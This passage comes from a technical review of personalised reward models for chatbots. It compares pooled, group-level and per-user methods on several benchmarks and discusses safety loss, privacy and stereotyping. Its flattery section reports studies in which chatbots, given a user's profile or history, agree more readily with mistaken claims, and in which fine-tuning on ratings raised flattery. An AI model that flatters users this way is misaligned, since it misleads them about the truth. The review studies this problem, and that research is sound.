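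What is missing is repeated judgments by the same people on the same pairs, with several members of each group judging every pair. A researcher could then measure how often two choices match when they come from the same person, from two members of the same group, and from two people picked at random. In the example with groups A and B, these rates are 70%, 52% and 50%, and they are enough to recover the three parts of the variance:

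between-group variation = (0.52 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.01

within-group variation = (0.70 − 0.52) / 2 = 0.09

noise = (1 − 0.70) / 2 = 0.15.

Repeating a question within the same hour measures carelessness and indecision, while repeating it after a month also includes changes of mood. The difference between the two rates would show how much of the spread in Arena votes could come from mood. People may remember a recent choice and repeat it, so the researcher should put other questions in between and swap the positions of the answers.

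Such a study is affordable. To estimate within 2 percentage points how often people agree with themselves, a researcher would need about 2,100 repeated comparisons if they were all independent, and somewhat more in practice because each person would supply several. The researcher should report political questions, factual questions and matters of style separately, since group membership probably explains much more of the disagreement on political questions. If people agree with themselves a month later hardly more often than they agree with other members of their group, a group-level model captures nearly everything a developer can predict. The larger the gap between those two rates, the more there is to gain from modelling each user.

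## How many judgments a personal model needs

Suppose a developer has five judgments from Nadia and thousands from people like her. The group's average is a precise estimate of other people's taste, while the average of Nadia's own judgments estimates hers from a small sample. A short calculation shows when each average is the better guide to her taste and how to combine them.

### Where the group and the individual break even

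Take a single number for each user, such as how much the user likes detailed answers. Members of a group vary around a known mean μ with variance τ², and one judgment reveals a user's taste with a noise variance of σ². If the developer predicts μ for everyone, the average squared error is τ². If the developer instead uses the average of a user's own n judgments, the error is σ²/n. The two predictions are equally good when

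n = σ²/τ².

With fewer judgments the group's mean is better, and with more the user's own average is.

The developer can also blend the two. If the user's own average gets a weight of w and the group's mean gets the rest, the error is

w² σ²/n + (1 − w)² τ²,

which is lowest at

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

At that weight the error is (1 − w)τ², so putting 20% of the weight on the user's own judgments removes 20% of the group prediction's error. The table uses σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.05, which puts the break-even point at 20 judgments.

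| Judgments | Error of the group's mean | Error of the user's own average | Best weight on the user's own average | Error of the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 83% | 0.008 |

An estimate based only on five of a user's judgments has four times the error of the group's mean, but combining those judgments with the mean cuts the mean's error by a fifth.

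Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the overall mean. Gelman and Hill (2007), in *Multilevel linear models*, use the same weights to estimate home radon levels in 85 Minnesota counties. The county with the highest average had only two measurements, so its rank was probably due to luck. The break-even point in their data was about five measurements per county.

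The more alike a group's members are, the more judgments a user has to supply before their own average beats the group's mean. If clustering halves τ² to 0.025, that number rises from 20 to 40.

In practice the developer must also estimate μ and τ², but this loses little accuracy when there are many users. Efron and Hastie (2016), in *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, use partly artificial data from 1970 to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their first 90 attempts. Predicting from each player's own record gave a total squared error of 0.0425, predicting the overall mean for everyone gave 0.0266, and a blend of the two gave 0.0218. The blend put about a third of the weight on the player's own record, which implies a break-even point of roughly 175 attempts.

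The blend lowered the total error but was less accurate for unusual players. In 1,000 simulated seasons, it put Roberto Clemente, the best hitter of the 18, below his true average every time. Its typical error for him was 0.077, compared with 0.049 for his own record. The blend was also less accurate for the second-best hitter and the two weakest.

Users with unusual tastes face the same problem. With 20 judgments per user in the table above, the blend is worse than the user's own average for anyone more than 1.7 standard deviations from the group's mean, or about 8% of users if tastes follow a bell curve. Efron and Hastie describe a remedy that stops the blend from moving an estimate more than one standard error from the person's own average. This lowered the error for Clemente to 0.056 and kept most of the benefit for the others.

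### From one taste to a reward model

The break-even point depends on the taste. In the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, users' tastes for emoji had a variance of about 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. A user's choice between two otherwise equal answers, only one of which has emoji, measures this taste with a noise variance of about 4. Four such choices are enough to break even, provided the user's taste doesn't change. But only 11% of the responses contained emoji, so about one random pair in five would have emoji in just one answer. The user would have to make about 20 comparisons to supply four useful ones.

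A reward model also needs more than one number per user. If d separate weights contribute equally to a total variance of τ², the break-even point rises to roughly dσ²/τ². With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.05, that is about 100 judgments for five weights and 640 for 32 weights. This is why designs that learn a user's taste from a few judgments fit few personal weights, and why it helps to start those weights from typical values.

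Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tried the blend on 1,394 PRISM participants, who rated answers from 0 to 100. A shared reward model gives each answer a score r, and each participant j gets a personal formula for turning scores into ratings:

rating = α_j r + β_j.

Here α_j measures how strongly the participant's ratings respond to the score, and β_j how generous those ratings are. With one formula for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points. Using a separate formula for each participant reduced it to 23.7, and pulling each person's α and β towards the average reduced it to 23.3. This adjustment gave a smaller error than the separate formula alone for 77% of participants.

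These gains don't help a chatbot choose between answers, because a personal formula with a positive α changes the size of the ratings but not their order. The reward model picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time with or without the personal adjustment. Most of the improvement remained when Raj scrambled the scores so that they carried no information, because it came from learning how generously each person rated.

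### Eight methods compared

Dong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of pooled and personal reward models, using Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023. They chose three datasets in which people disagree to very different degrees:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | How often the majority's choice matches a given user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
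| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models in place of people | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

P-SOUPS gives its simulated users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so the majority's choice is almost useless for predicting what any one of them prefers. In PersonalLLM, most users agree on most pairs, but one user usually sides with the minority. The simulated users in both datasets never contradict themselves, which keeps σ² low and makes their tastes easier to learn than those of real people.

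The best method learns an embedding for each user and trains one shared reward model on everybody's judgments. For each judgment, the training penalty is

−a log P(choice, given the user's embedding) − (1 − a) log P(choice, given a generic embedding),

where a sets the balance between the two parts. The generic part teaches the reward model what users have in common. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of users from the training data, with the largest training set for each dataset.

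| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| User's ID in front of the question | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Similar past judgments in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Variational preference learning | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO, treating each user as a group | 81% | 59% | 51% |
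| Separate reward model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Shared reward model with user embeddings | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Training a separate reward model for each user is a strong baseline. On the two simulated datasets, the separate models did better than everything except the shared model, without using anyone else's judgments. The shared model scored 2 points higher than the separate models on PersonalLLM and 6 points higher on each of the other datasets.

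The benefit of personalising depended mainly on how much people disagreed. On P-SOUPS, the shared model beat the pooled model by 37 points. On the Reddit summaries, it led by only 4 points, and separate models did slightly worse than the pooled model. The majority's choice matched each Reddit rater's choice at least 81% of the time, partly because the majority includes the rater's own vote. Since the pooled model reached only 64%, improving it might help these raters more than personalising would.

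The results from the smallest training sets, of 1,000 judgments, fit the break-even calculation. On the Reddit summaries, where tastes vary little, the pooled model was right 59% of the time and separate models 56%. On P-SOUPS, where tastes vary widely, separate models were right 74% of the time and the pooled model was at chance.

With 1,000 judgments from P-SOUPS, the shared model reached only 55%, far below the separate models, but with 10,000 it beat them by 83% to 79%. This result goes against the usual argument for sharing, that it helps most when data are scarce. A shared model must first learn how users differ, and until it does, the judgments of users who want opposite things interfere with one another.

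Including judgments in the prompt worked poorly, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer models have done better with such examples on surveys.

### The user who disagrees with everyone

User 8 in PersonalLLM agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. Results for individual users show how differently the methods treat this minority of one:

| Method | Users 1 to 6 | User 7 | User 8 | Average |
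|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 73–86% | 58% | 35% | 72% |
| Separate reward models | 77–89% | 73% | 71% | 81% |
| Shared model with user embeddings | 83–95% | 88% | 57% | 84% |
| GPO | 46–84% | 49% | 81% | 72% |

The shared model has the best average and is the best or nearly the best for the first seven users, but user 8 would do much better with a separate model. This is Clemente's problem again, since a method that learns from everyone pulls its predictions for an unusual user towards other users' preferences. User 8's tastes aren't hard to predict, because reversing the pooled model's predictions would give the right answer for user 8 65% of the time, which is better than the shared model does.

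GPO predicted user 8's choices best of all, but its predictions for users 2 and 7 were slightly worse than chance, and its average accuracy was no higher than the pooled model's. Variational preference learning had exactly the same accuracy as the pooled model for all eight users, possibly because it gave them all the same description.

Separate reward models served users 2 and 3 slightly worse than the pooled model did, because their tastes are close enough to the majority's for other people's judgments to be useful. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would choose the pooled model and might never notice how poorly it serves user 8. Also reporting the accuracy for the worst-served user would reveal the problem.

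### Does personal training make a reward model less safe?

Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%. To test this, they took a reward model that already did well on both, trained it further on each dataset, and checked it on RewardBench. This public test measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to whichever of two answers is already known to be better.

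| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Separate models, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Pooled model, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate models, PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| Pooled model, PersonalLLM | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Separate models, Reddit summaries | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| Pooled model, Reddit summaries | 87% | 83% | 95% |

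The separate models' 20-point loss was on ordinary chat. They lost at most 10 points on safety and at most 7 on reasoning. The pooled model lost more in every comparison. After training on P-SOUPS, it lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning.

In these results, the loss of safety is more likely to come from further training on data with few examples of safety or careful reasoning than from modelling each user. Contradictory judgments seem to make the damage worse, since the pooled model was damaged most on the dataset where users disagree most. The averages could still hide one user whose reward model has become much less safe than the others, so a developer should run the safety test on every personal model.

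### Tests on real users

Real people supply far fewer judgments than the users in these experiments. Ryan and colleagues built the benchmark PersonalRewardBench from 131 Arena users with a median of 7 judgments each and 723 PRISM participants with a median of 22. Those judgments have to provide both the examples of a person's taste and the test cases. The benchmark includes only users with at least five judgments, questions that a language model considered open to personal taste, and pairs of answers on which five language models disagreed. These filters make it harder than everyday use and exclude many of the pairs on which a single standard would work well.

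The SynthesizeMe method describes a user in words. A language model generates possible reasons why the user preferred certain answers, and the method keeps the reasons that help predict some of the user's other choices. The language model then writes a short persona based on these reasons. Finally, the method selects the user's most informative past judgments and gives them, along with the persona, to a language model to predict new choices.

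With Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, this raised accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6% on Arena and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM. Each extra judgment from an Arena user added about 0.8 points, up to 15, the most that Ryan and colleagues tested. But an ordinary pooled reward model, fine-tuned on the two datasets, scored 68.3% on Arena and 64.3% on PRISM without any information about the user. It was also more accurate than GPO, variational preference learning and PAL. Adding personas and examples to the pooled model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

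The pooled model had the advantage of learning from all of both datasets, including the users and pairs that the benchmark leaves out, but a developer who pooled data would have the same advantage.

The personas seem fairly generic. PRISM participants had described what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues asked another language model whether each persona matched its owner's description. With the largest model they used, it found a strong match for 56% of personas, but also for 46% to 47% of personas paired with a random participant.

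*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) reported a stronger result. Its reward model is given three of a user's past judgments and writes an analysis of what the user seems to want from this particular answer. It then turns the analysis into a list of weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. The same person can therefore get different criteria for a request for music and a question about moral responsibility.

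P-GenRM first learns from worked examples. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of

0.5 × (how well the analysis covers the user's stated preferences) + 1 if it scores the preferred answer higher.

The last stage of training focuses on difficult pairs. On PersonalRewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 72.7% of the time on Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled model of the same size. Averaging 16 separate analyses of the user with 8 based on similar users raised its accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1%.

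Part of this lead could come from reasoning about the answers before scoring them, which the pooled model doesn't do. A version that used only the preferences of eight similar users offers a partial check. It scored 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the pooled model on both. The user's own judgments therefore seem to provide something that reasoning and similar users' preferences don't.

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (October 2026) tried to get more out of the same few judgments by also training on answers that nobody had judged. Their method first learns a user's taste from real judgments. It then labels each unjudged answer as one the user would like or dislike, discards the uncertain cases, and trains again on the rest.

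This requires scores that are comparable from one question to another, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide. Suppose it scores two answers to one question 101 and 100, and two answers to another question 1 and 0. It may be right about both pairs, but the rejected answer to the first question scores far above the preferred answer to the second. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty to the training:

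average of ((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)².

The penalty pushes the midpoint of each pair towards zero, so both pairs in the example would become 0.5 and −0.5. One threshold per user can then separate the answers the user would probably like from the others.

The table compares the three methods with pooled reward models. All the figures come from language models with 8 billion parameters. The SynthesizeMe rows show the pooled model with personas and examples added. PerSPL's Arena test doesn't select contentious pairs, which is probably why all its scores there are higher.

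| Method and users | Judgments per user | Pooled model | Personal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, Arena | 7 (median, including the test) | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| SynthesizeMe, PRISM | 22 (median, including the test) | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| P-GenRM, Arena | 3 | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, PRISM | 3 | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| PerSPL, Arena, known users | 25 | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| PerSPL, Arena, new users | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
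| PerSPL, Reddit summaries, known users | 100 | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| PerSPL, Reddit summaries, new users | 50 | 64.3% | 70.1% |

PerSPL's lead on Arena is only suggestive, because the test covers 38 people and 571 comparisons, and any of these accuracies could easily be off by 2 points. Its lead on the Reddit summaries is larger, but little of it comes from the unjudged answers. Trained without those answers or the penalty, the same model still predicted 69.5% of known users' choices and 69.7% of new users'. LoRe, which has the same design, reached 65.3% and 68.4% in the same test, so the details of training seem to matter more than the unjudged answers.

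GPO looks better on Arena than on PersonalRewardBench. With embeddings from a recent reward model, it scored 77.7% for new Arena users, almost the same as the pooled model. Better embeddings and easier pairs probably both helped, but information about the user still gave GPO no advantage over the pooled model.

### The new-user problem

If someone has given no judgments, their own data gets zero weight in the blend, and the prediction comes entirely from the group's mean or a pooled model. Nearly everyone on Arena has given almost none. The public dataset Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. After removing ties and setting aside a fifth of each person's votes for testing, Xu and colleagues found only 38 people with at least 25 votes left. With a break-even point of 20 judgments, someone with 2.5 should have their own data weighted at 11%.

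An obvious shortcut is to find an existing user with similar tastes and borrow their reward model. Dong and colleagues tried this on PersonalLLM, along with two other ways of serving a new user:

| Method | 30 judgments | 100 judgments | 300 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Most similar user's reward model | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, fine-tuned on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
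| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Reusing an existing user's reward model hardly helped, which isn't surprising with so few to choose from. Fine-tuning the pooled model made it slightly worse, as the break-even calculation suggests for a large model and a small sample. GPO nearly matched the 85% reached by separate reward models trained on the new users' full data.

This success seems to conflict with GPO's failure on P-SOUPS, where its accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% however many judgments it trained on. Much of the difference comes from the data, because P-SOUPS users have no common taste that a model could rely on. On PersonalLLM, GPO also did reasonably well for known users, and even the pooled model was right about three times in four.

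The rest may come from how the methods adapt. GPO, here applied to single users, never changes the language model that supplies its embeddings, so it can learn a preference for expertise or style only if the embeddings already make that quality easy to detect. The methods that did best on P-SOUPS fine-tuned the language model, so they could learn to detect such qualities. But they need many judgments from each user, while GPO can use a new user's judgments immediately. Dong and colleagues didn't test new users on P-SOUPS, so it is unclear whether GPO keeps this advantage when people want opposite things.

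Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on real users in Arena and found that its accuracy was 59.8% with one past judgment, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The pooled model's accuracy was 67.2%, so P-GenRM needs about three judgments to match it, far fewer than the 20 in the worked example.

One possible reason is that real tastes vary more than the example assumes, especially on pairs selected for disagreement. Another is that a language model has learned which preferences tend to go together, so it can infer several from one choice. But the pattern is odd, because each extra judgment should add a little less than the one before, and here the third adds 8 points and the fourth adds nothing. The margins of error are about 2 points, and Zhang and colleagues also chose three judgments for their main experiments, so the exact threshold may not carry over to other systems.

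Extra judgments can also add very little accuracy once a model has a rough estimate of a user's preferences. Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on simulated users who weighed five qualities differently. Its accuracy rose only from 65.5% to 66.0% as the number of judgments from each new user increased from 10 to 50. A developer with a design like this would gain more by collecting ten judgments from each of five new users than fifty from one. Until a user has supplied the first few judgments, the pooled model's score is safer to use.

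## Whether better predictions give better answers, and what personalising costs

Most tests of reward models use pairs of finished answers and count how often the model scores the user's preferred answer higher. But users receive new answers that a chatbot writes under the reward model's influence, and a higher test score doesn't guarantee that those answers will be better.

In theory, a more accurate reward model should lead to better answers. Suppose the appeal of possible answers follows a bell curve, and the model's errors are random and vary as much as the appeal does. The model then picks the better of two answers 75% of the time. In best-of-n sampling with 16 answers, its choice is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical answer, compared with 1.77 for a perfect model and 0.80 for one that is right 65% of the time. But real errors aren't random. If a reward model overrates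 long answers, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 also selects for length, and a test on ordinary pairs may barely detect this bias.

### Ranking answers and writing them

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accuracy carries over to writing. They consider it too expensive to fine-tune a chatbot for each user, and best-of-n sampling too slow, so they used reward-guided decoding. At each step, the system takes the chatbot's likeliest next word fragments and scores each one:

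score = log P(fragment, given the text so far) + λ × r(fragment, given the text so far and the user).

It adds the fragment with the highest score and repeats the process. The number λ sets how much the reward model influences the writing.

The tests covered new users from three datasets: 31 raters of Reddit summaries, 139 PRISM participants, and 126 researchers in a new collection called Pref-LaMP. For each abstract of a researcher's paper, Pref-LaMP uses the real title as the preferred answer and the title of a similar paper as the rejected one. Rezk and colleagues could therefore compare the chatbot's title directly with the real one.

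They first checked whether the combined score still ranked the preferred answer higher. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe was 83% accurate alone and 81% accurate when combined with the chatbot. A design with a small separate network for each user fell from 77% to between 50% and 55%, although the chatbot's own probabilities were right at least 62% of the time. Across methods, the rank correlation between accuracy alone and accuracy when combined was only 0.08 to 0.31. On PRISM, no personal reward model was as accurate as the pooled one.

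The table shows the results when a chatbot with 7 billion parameters wrote the titles. Word overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words the chatbot's title shares with the real one.

| Method | Accuracy at picking the real title | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | – | 45.5 |
| Guided by a pooled reward model | 85% | 46.0 |
| Guided by LoRe | 66% | 46.0 |
| Guided by PReF | 51% | 45.8 |
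| Eight random examples from the user in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Eight similar examples from the user in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy, but this made no difference to the titles, and neither improved much on the chatbot alone. One likely reason is that these reward models were trained to score finished answers, while guided decoding requires scores for unfinished ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because a method designed to score one fragment at a time reached only 45.2.

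The results also show that it is misleading to test guidance with the same reward model that provided it. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had helped to produce above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. A developer who relied on this win rate would conclude that the guidance was a great success.

Putting the user's examples in the prompt beat every reward-guided method for chatbots with 3 billion or more parameters, but didn't help at 0.5 billion. Today's chatbots are far more capable than the 2024 models in this experiment, which favours prompting. But some of the gain may not be personal, because examples can also teach a chatbot how titles look in general, and similar papers share vocabulary. A test with another researcher's examples would show how much of the gain is personal.

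Prompting did badly with live users in *PRISM-X*. Participants saw four answers to the same opening question and chose the personally fine-tuned chatbot's answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled one's 28.5%, the generic one's 22.0% and the prompted one's 17.7%. The prompts described the participant instead of giving examples of what they had liked. The prompted chatbots also gave shorter answers, and each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted chatbots' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant.

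The two results are therefore compatible, and Fradkin and colleagues' simulations also favour specific instructions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends combining prompts for the immediate context with training for stable tastes. It argues that prompts have to compress a long history and make mostly superficial changes to an answer.

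### A benchmark built from personal criteria

A poor test could also explain why accuracy fails to predict good answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test meant to separate personal fit from general quality. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them.

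Human annotators rated how well the answers met the personal criteria on a scale of 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The preferred answers also scored higher on general quality, but by much less. For questions about society and culture, their helpfulness averaged 4.97, compared with 4.30 for the rejected answers.

Most of the reward models received no information about the user. The best of these, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. When Ma and colleagues supplied the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. Many preferences are evidently common to most users, and the model can easily judge the others when given the user's criteria.

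Inferring a user's criteria is harder. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt generally made existing reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. GPO scored 59% to 68% with one language model's embeddings, but the benchmark has only one question per user, so GPO had none of the earlier judgments it normally uses.

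Ma and colleagues then used six general-purpose reward models to steer a small chatbot, and had a language model score its answers against each user's criteria. With best-of-n sampling from 16 answers, every reward model raised the average score, from 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.23. Reinforcement learning was riskier, because the researchers put no limit on how far it could change the chatbot. With this method, the best reward model raised the score to 0.33 and the worst lowered it to 0.08.

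Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of these results, but the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was only 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Ranking six models at random would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Most of the mismatch comes from a single reward model, which had the lowest accuracy but led to the second-best answers under both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. Six models are too few to show whether the benchmark predicts answer quality.

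Both studies nevertheless imply that an accuracy score isn't enough to choose a reward model, and that a developer has to test the answers users will receive. Both also found that an ordinary pooled model can match or beat personal designs at ranking answers. Neither shows that accuracy is irrelevant, since Rezk and colleagues tested one rather fragile way of using a reward model, and Ma and colleagues' reward models had no information about the users.

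### Personal models that favour the majority

Personal reward models can also reproduce the unfairness they were meant to fix. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind GPO, measured accuracy separately for simulated users with common and uncommon tastes. In their version of PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users who agree least with the others. In a second dataset, each user prefers one of five writing styles, and three of the styles have only 5% of the users each.

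| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | Styles, minority | Styles, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| GPO, treating each user as a group | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| Variational preference learning | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| User embeddings | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| User embeddings, extra weight on the minority | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
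| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

On PersonalLLM, GPO was less accurate for the minority than the pooled model. Training rewards accuracy over all the judgments, so a model can score well by learning the common tastes and ignoring signs that a user doesn't share them. Dong and colleagues had found the opposite on their version of PersonalLLM, where GPO was the best method for the most unusual of eight users. GPO's accuracy for minorities therefore seems to depend on the mix of users and the amount of data.

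PAFO starts with a personal reward model trained on everyone, then trains a copy further on each minority group. On PersonalLLM, this specialist reached 87% for the minority but only 74% for the majority. A developer also can't usually tell which specialist a new user needs. PAFO therefore trains one final model to imitate the right specialist for each user. If m is the final model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and t is the specialist's, the training penalty is

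−a log σ(m) + (1 − a) × [−σ(t) log σ(m) − (1 − σ(t)) log(1 − σ(m))].

The first part rewards predicting the user's actual choice. The second is lowest when the final model gives the same probability as the specialist. The number a sets the balance between the two parts. The developer needs to know each user's group during training, but not when the model is in use.

PAFO's advantage over giving the minority more weight is small. On PersonalLLM, it amounts to 5 of the minority's 300 test pairs. On the writing styles, extra weight lowered the majority's score by 2 points, and PAFO avoided that drop. Zhao and colleagues assumed that tastes are stable and didn't test with real people.

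Group-level models have a similar weakness when few training groups resemble a new community, and PAFO's remedy wouldn't help members who disagree with their own group.

### Limits that no user can change

Serving minority tastes more accurately isn't always desirable, because some people want a chatbot to produce abuse or propaganda. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue for personalisation within limits that apply to everyone. They accept that a single standard gives a few developers and raters too much power over what millions of people read. But one person's freedom to shape a chatbot can harm others, so they propose three levels of control:

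- **The law** rules out some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide.
- **The company** sets further limits on legal but harmful or disputed behaviour. One company might allow a chatbot with far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist positions.
- **The user** decides the rest, such as reading level and style.

A lower level can't override a higher one. A developer could apply this to best-of-n sampling by discarding every answer that breaks a shared rule before a personal reward model ranks the rest. This filter would also limit the harm if personal training made a reward model less safe, though in Dong and colleagues' tests the pooled models lost even more safety than the personal ones.

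The middle level is the most contentious, since it leaves political decisions to companies with commercial interests. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that any boundary involves a value judgment. Their scheme also works better for harm to other people than for harm to the user, such as flattery, which is legal and which many users would classify as a matter of style.

### Flattery

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, even when they are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), found that the winning answer in Arena votes was more agreeable 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time, with ties in the rest. The gap grew from 9 percentage points to 23 when the user had made a mistaken moral claim. In a dataset that sampled raters across five countries to study differences in values, the gap for such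 claims was −2 points. So the choice of raters affects how much flattery a reward model learns to favour.

Giving a chatbot information about the user makes inappropriate agreement more common. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 chatbots 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit such agreement from a chatbot talking to a particular invented person. Placing that person's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every chatbot, by 0.3 to 21 points. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the increase came from the match between the profile and the message.

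Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar effect with real conversations. They recorded 38 people using a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five language models for advice on personal conflicts. Adding a summary of the user's history made overly agreeable advice 45% more likely from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% more likely from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% more likely from GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

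The effects of personalisation also depend on the chatbot's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found that personalisation generally made them more emotionally validating. It also made them challenge users' assumptions more when they acted as advisers, but abandon their own positions more readily when they acted as social companions.

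These experiments put personal information in a prompt, and a personal reward model might behave differently. *PRISM-X* tests this more directly. Fine-tuning on participants' ratings raised flattery by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, and participants rated conversations 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of flattery. But the increase in flattery is an average over the personal and pooled chatbots, so much of it may come from training on any ratings, rather than from personalising.

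Group-level models probably have the same problem. If 70% of a group hold a false belief, a model like GPO may predict that belief correctly, and a developer who uses its predictions as rewards will train the chatbot to endorse the belief. This flatters the majority and misleads members who knew better.

### Privacy, narrowed views and stereotypes

A per-user model needs a record of each person's judgments or conversations, which may reveal more than the person intended. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 Mini inferred political views from two weeks of ordinary use, and 71% of participants rated its description at least somewhat accurate. Kirk and colleagues warned in 2024 that such records increase the risk of profiling and security breaches.

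People object less to personalisation when they supply the information deliberately. On average, *PRISM-X* participants rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit ratings or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits. This favours reward models trained on deliberate comparisons over chatbots that mine old conversations.

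GPO doesn't need individual records, but to use its predictions, the developer has to know or guess the user's group. If the groups are religions or political parties, that label may be more sensitive than a record of which summaries the user preferred. The developer can avoid the label by learning clusters from judgments, but then needs a record of each user's judgments.

The same inferences can narrow what people read. Jain and colleagues found that when a model correctly inferred a participant's politics, its explanations of political topics reflected that person's views more closely, by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. They found no such increase when it did not. The study measured the slant of the answers, not whether people's opinions became more extreme. Kirk and colleagues' warning about polarisation rests mainly on experience with social media and recommendation systems.

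A group-level model would also narrow views, by giving everyone in a political group the explanation its average member prefers. This is a form of stereotyping too, because it ignores the members who disagree. Per-user models are less prone to this once they have enough judgments from a user. For new users, many of these models rely on resemblance to other people, which Kirk and colleagues also count as possible profiling.

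### An experiment that would settle it

*PRISM-X* came closest to a decisive test, but none of its chatbots was fine-tuned on a group's judgments, and the personal ones relied on two-year-old ratings. A better experiment would collect about 30 fresh judgments from each participant and use them to train pooled, group-level and personal reward models on top of the same language model. Participants would then ask new questions of their own and choose between pairs of answers of similar length, without knowing which system produced them. Four comparisons would separate the possible sources of a gain:

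| Comparison | What a win for the first would show |
|---|---|
| Own group's model against the pooled model | Group-level modelling improves answers |
| Own group's model against another group's | The improvement fits this group |
| Own personal model against own group's model | Individual modelling adds something |
| Own personal model against another group member's | The improvement fits this person |

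Simulated participants can't replace real ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each *PRISM-X* participant and rank the chatbots after reading that person's conversations. It identified the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Overall, it ranked the pooled chatbot above the personal one, while the real participants ranked the personal one higher.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Judging by the first-answer choices in *PRISM-X*, a personal answer beats a pooled one about 53% of the time. Detecting so small an advantage reliably would take about 2,500 direct comparisons for each row of the table, or five from each of 500 people. The actual number would be somewhat higher because one person's choices resemble each other.

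If the researchers measured only which answers participants chose, flattering answers would score well. Some questions should therefore contain a false claim, and the researchers should check whether each system corrects it. They should also report win rates for participants with the least common tastes. To test whether personalising narrows people's views, they would have to randomly assign each participant to one system for several months, and measure participants' opinions and exposure to opposing arguments before and after.
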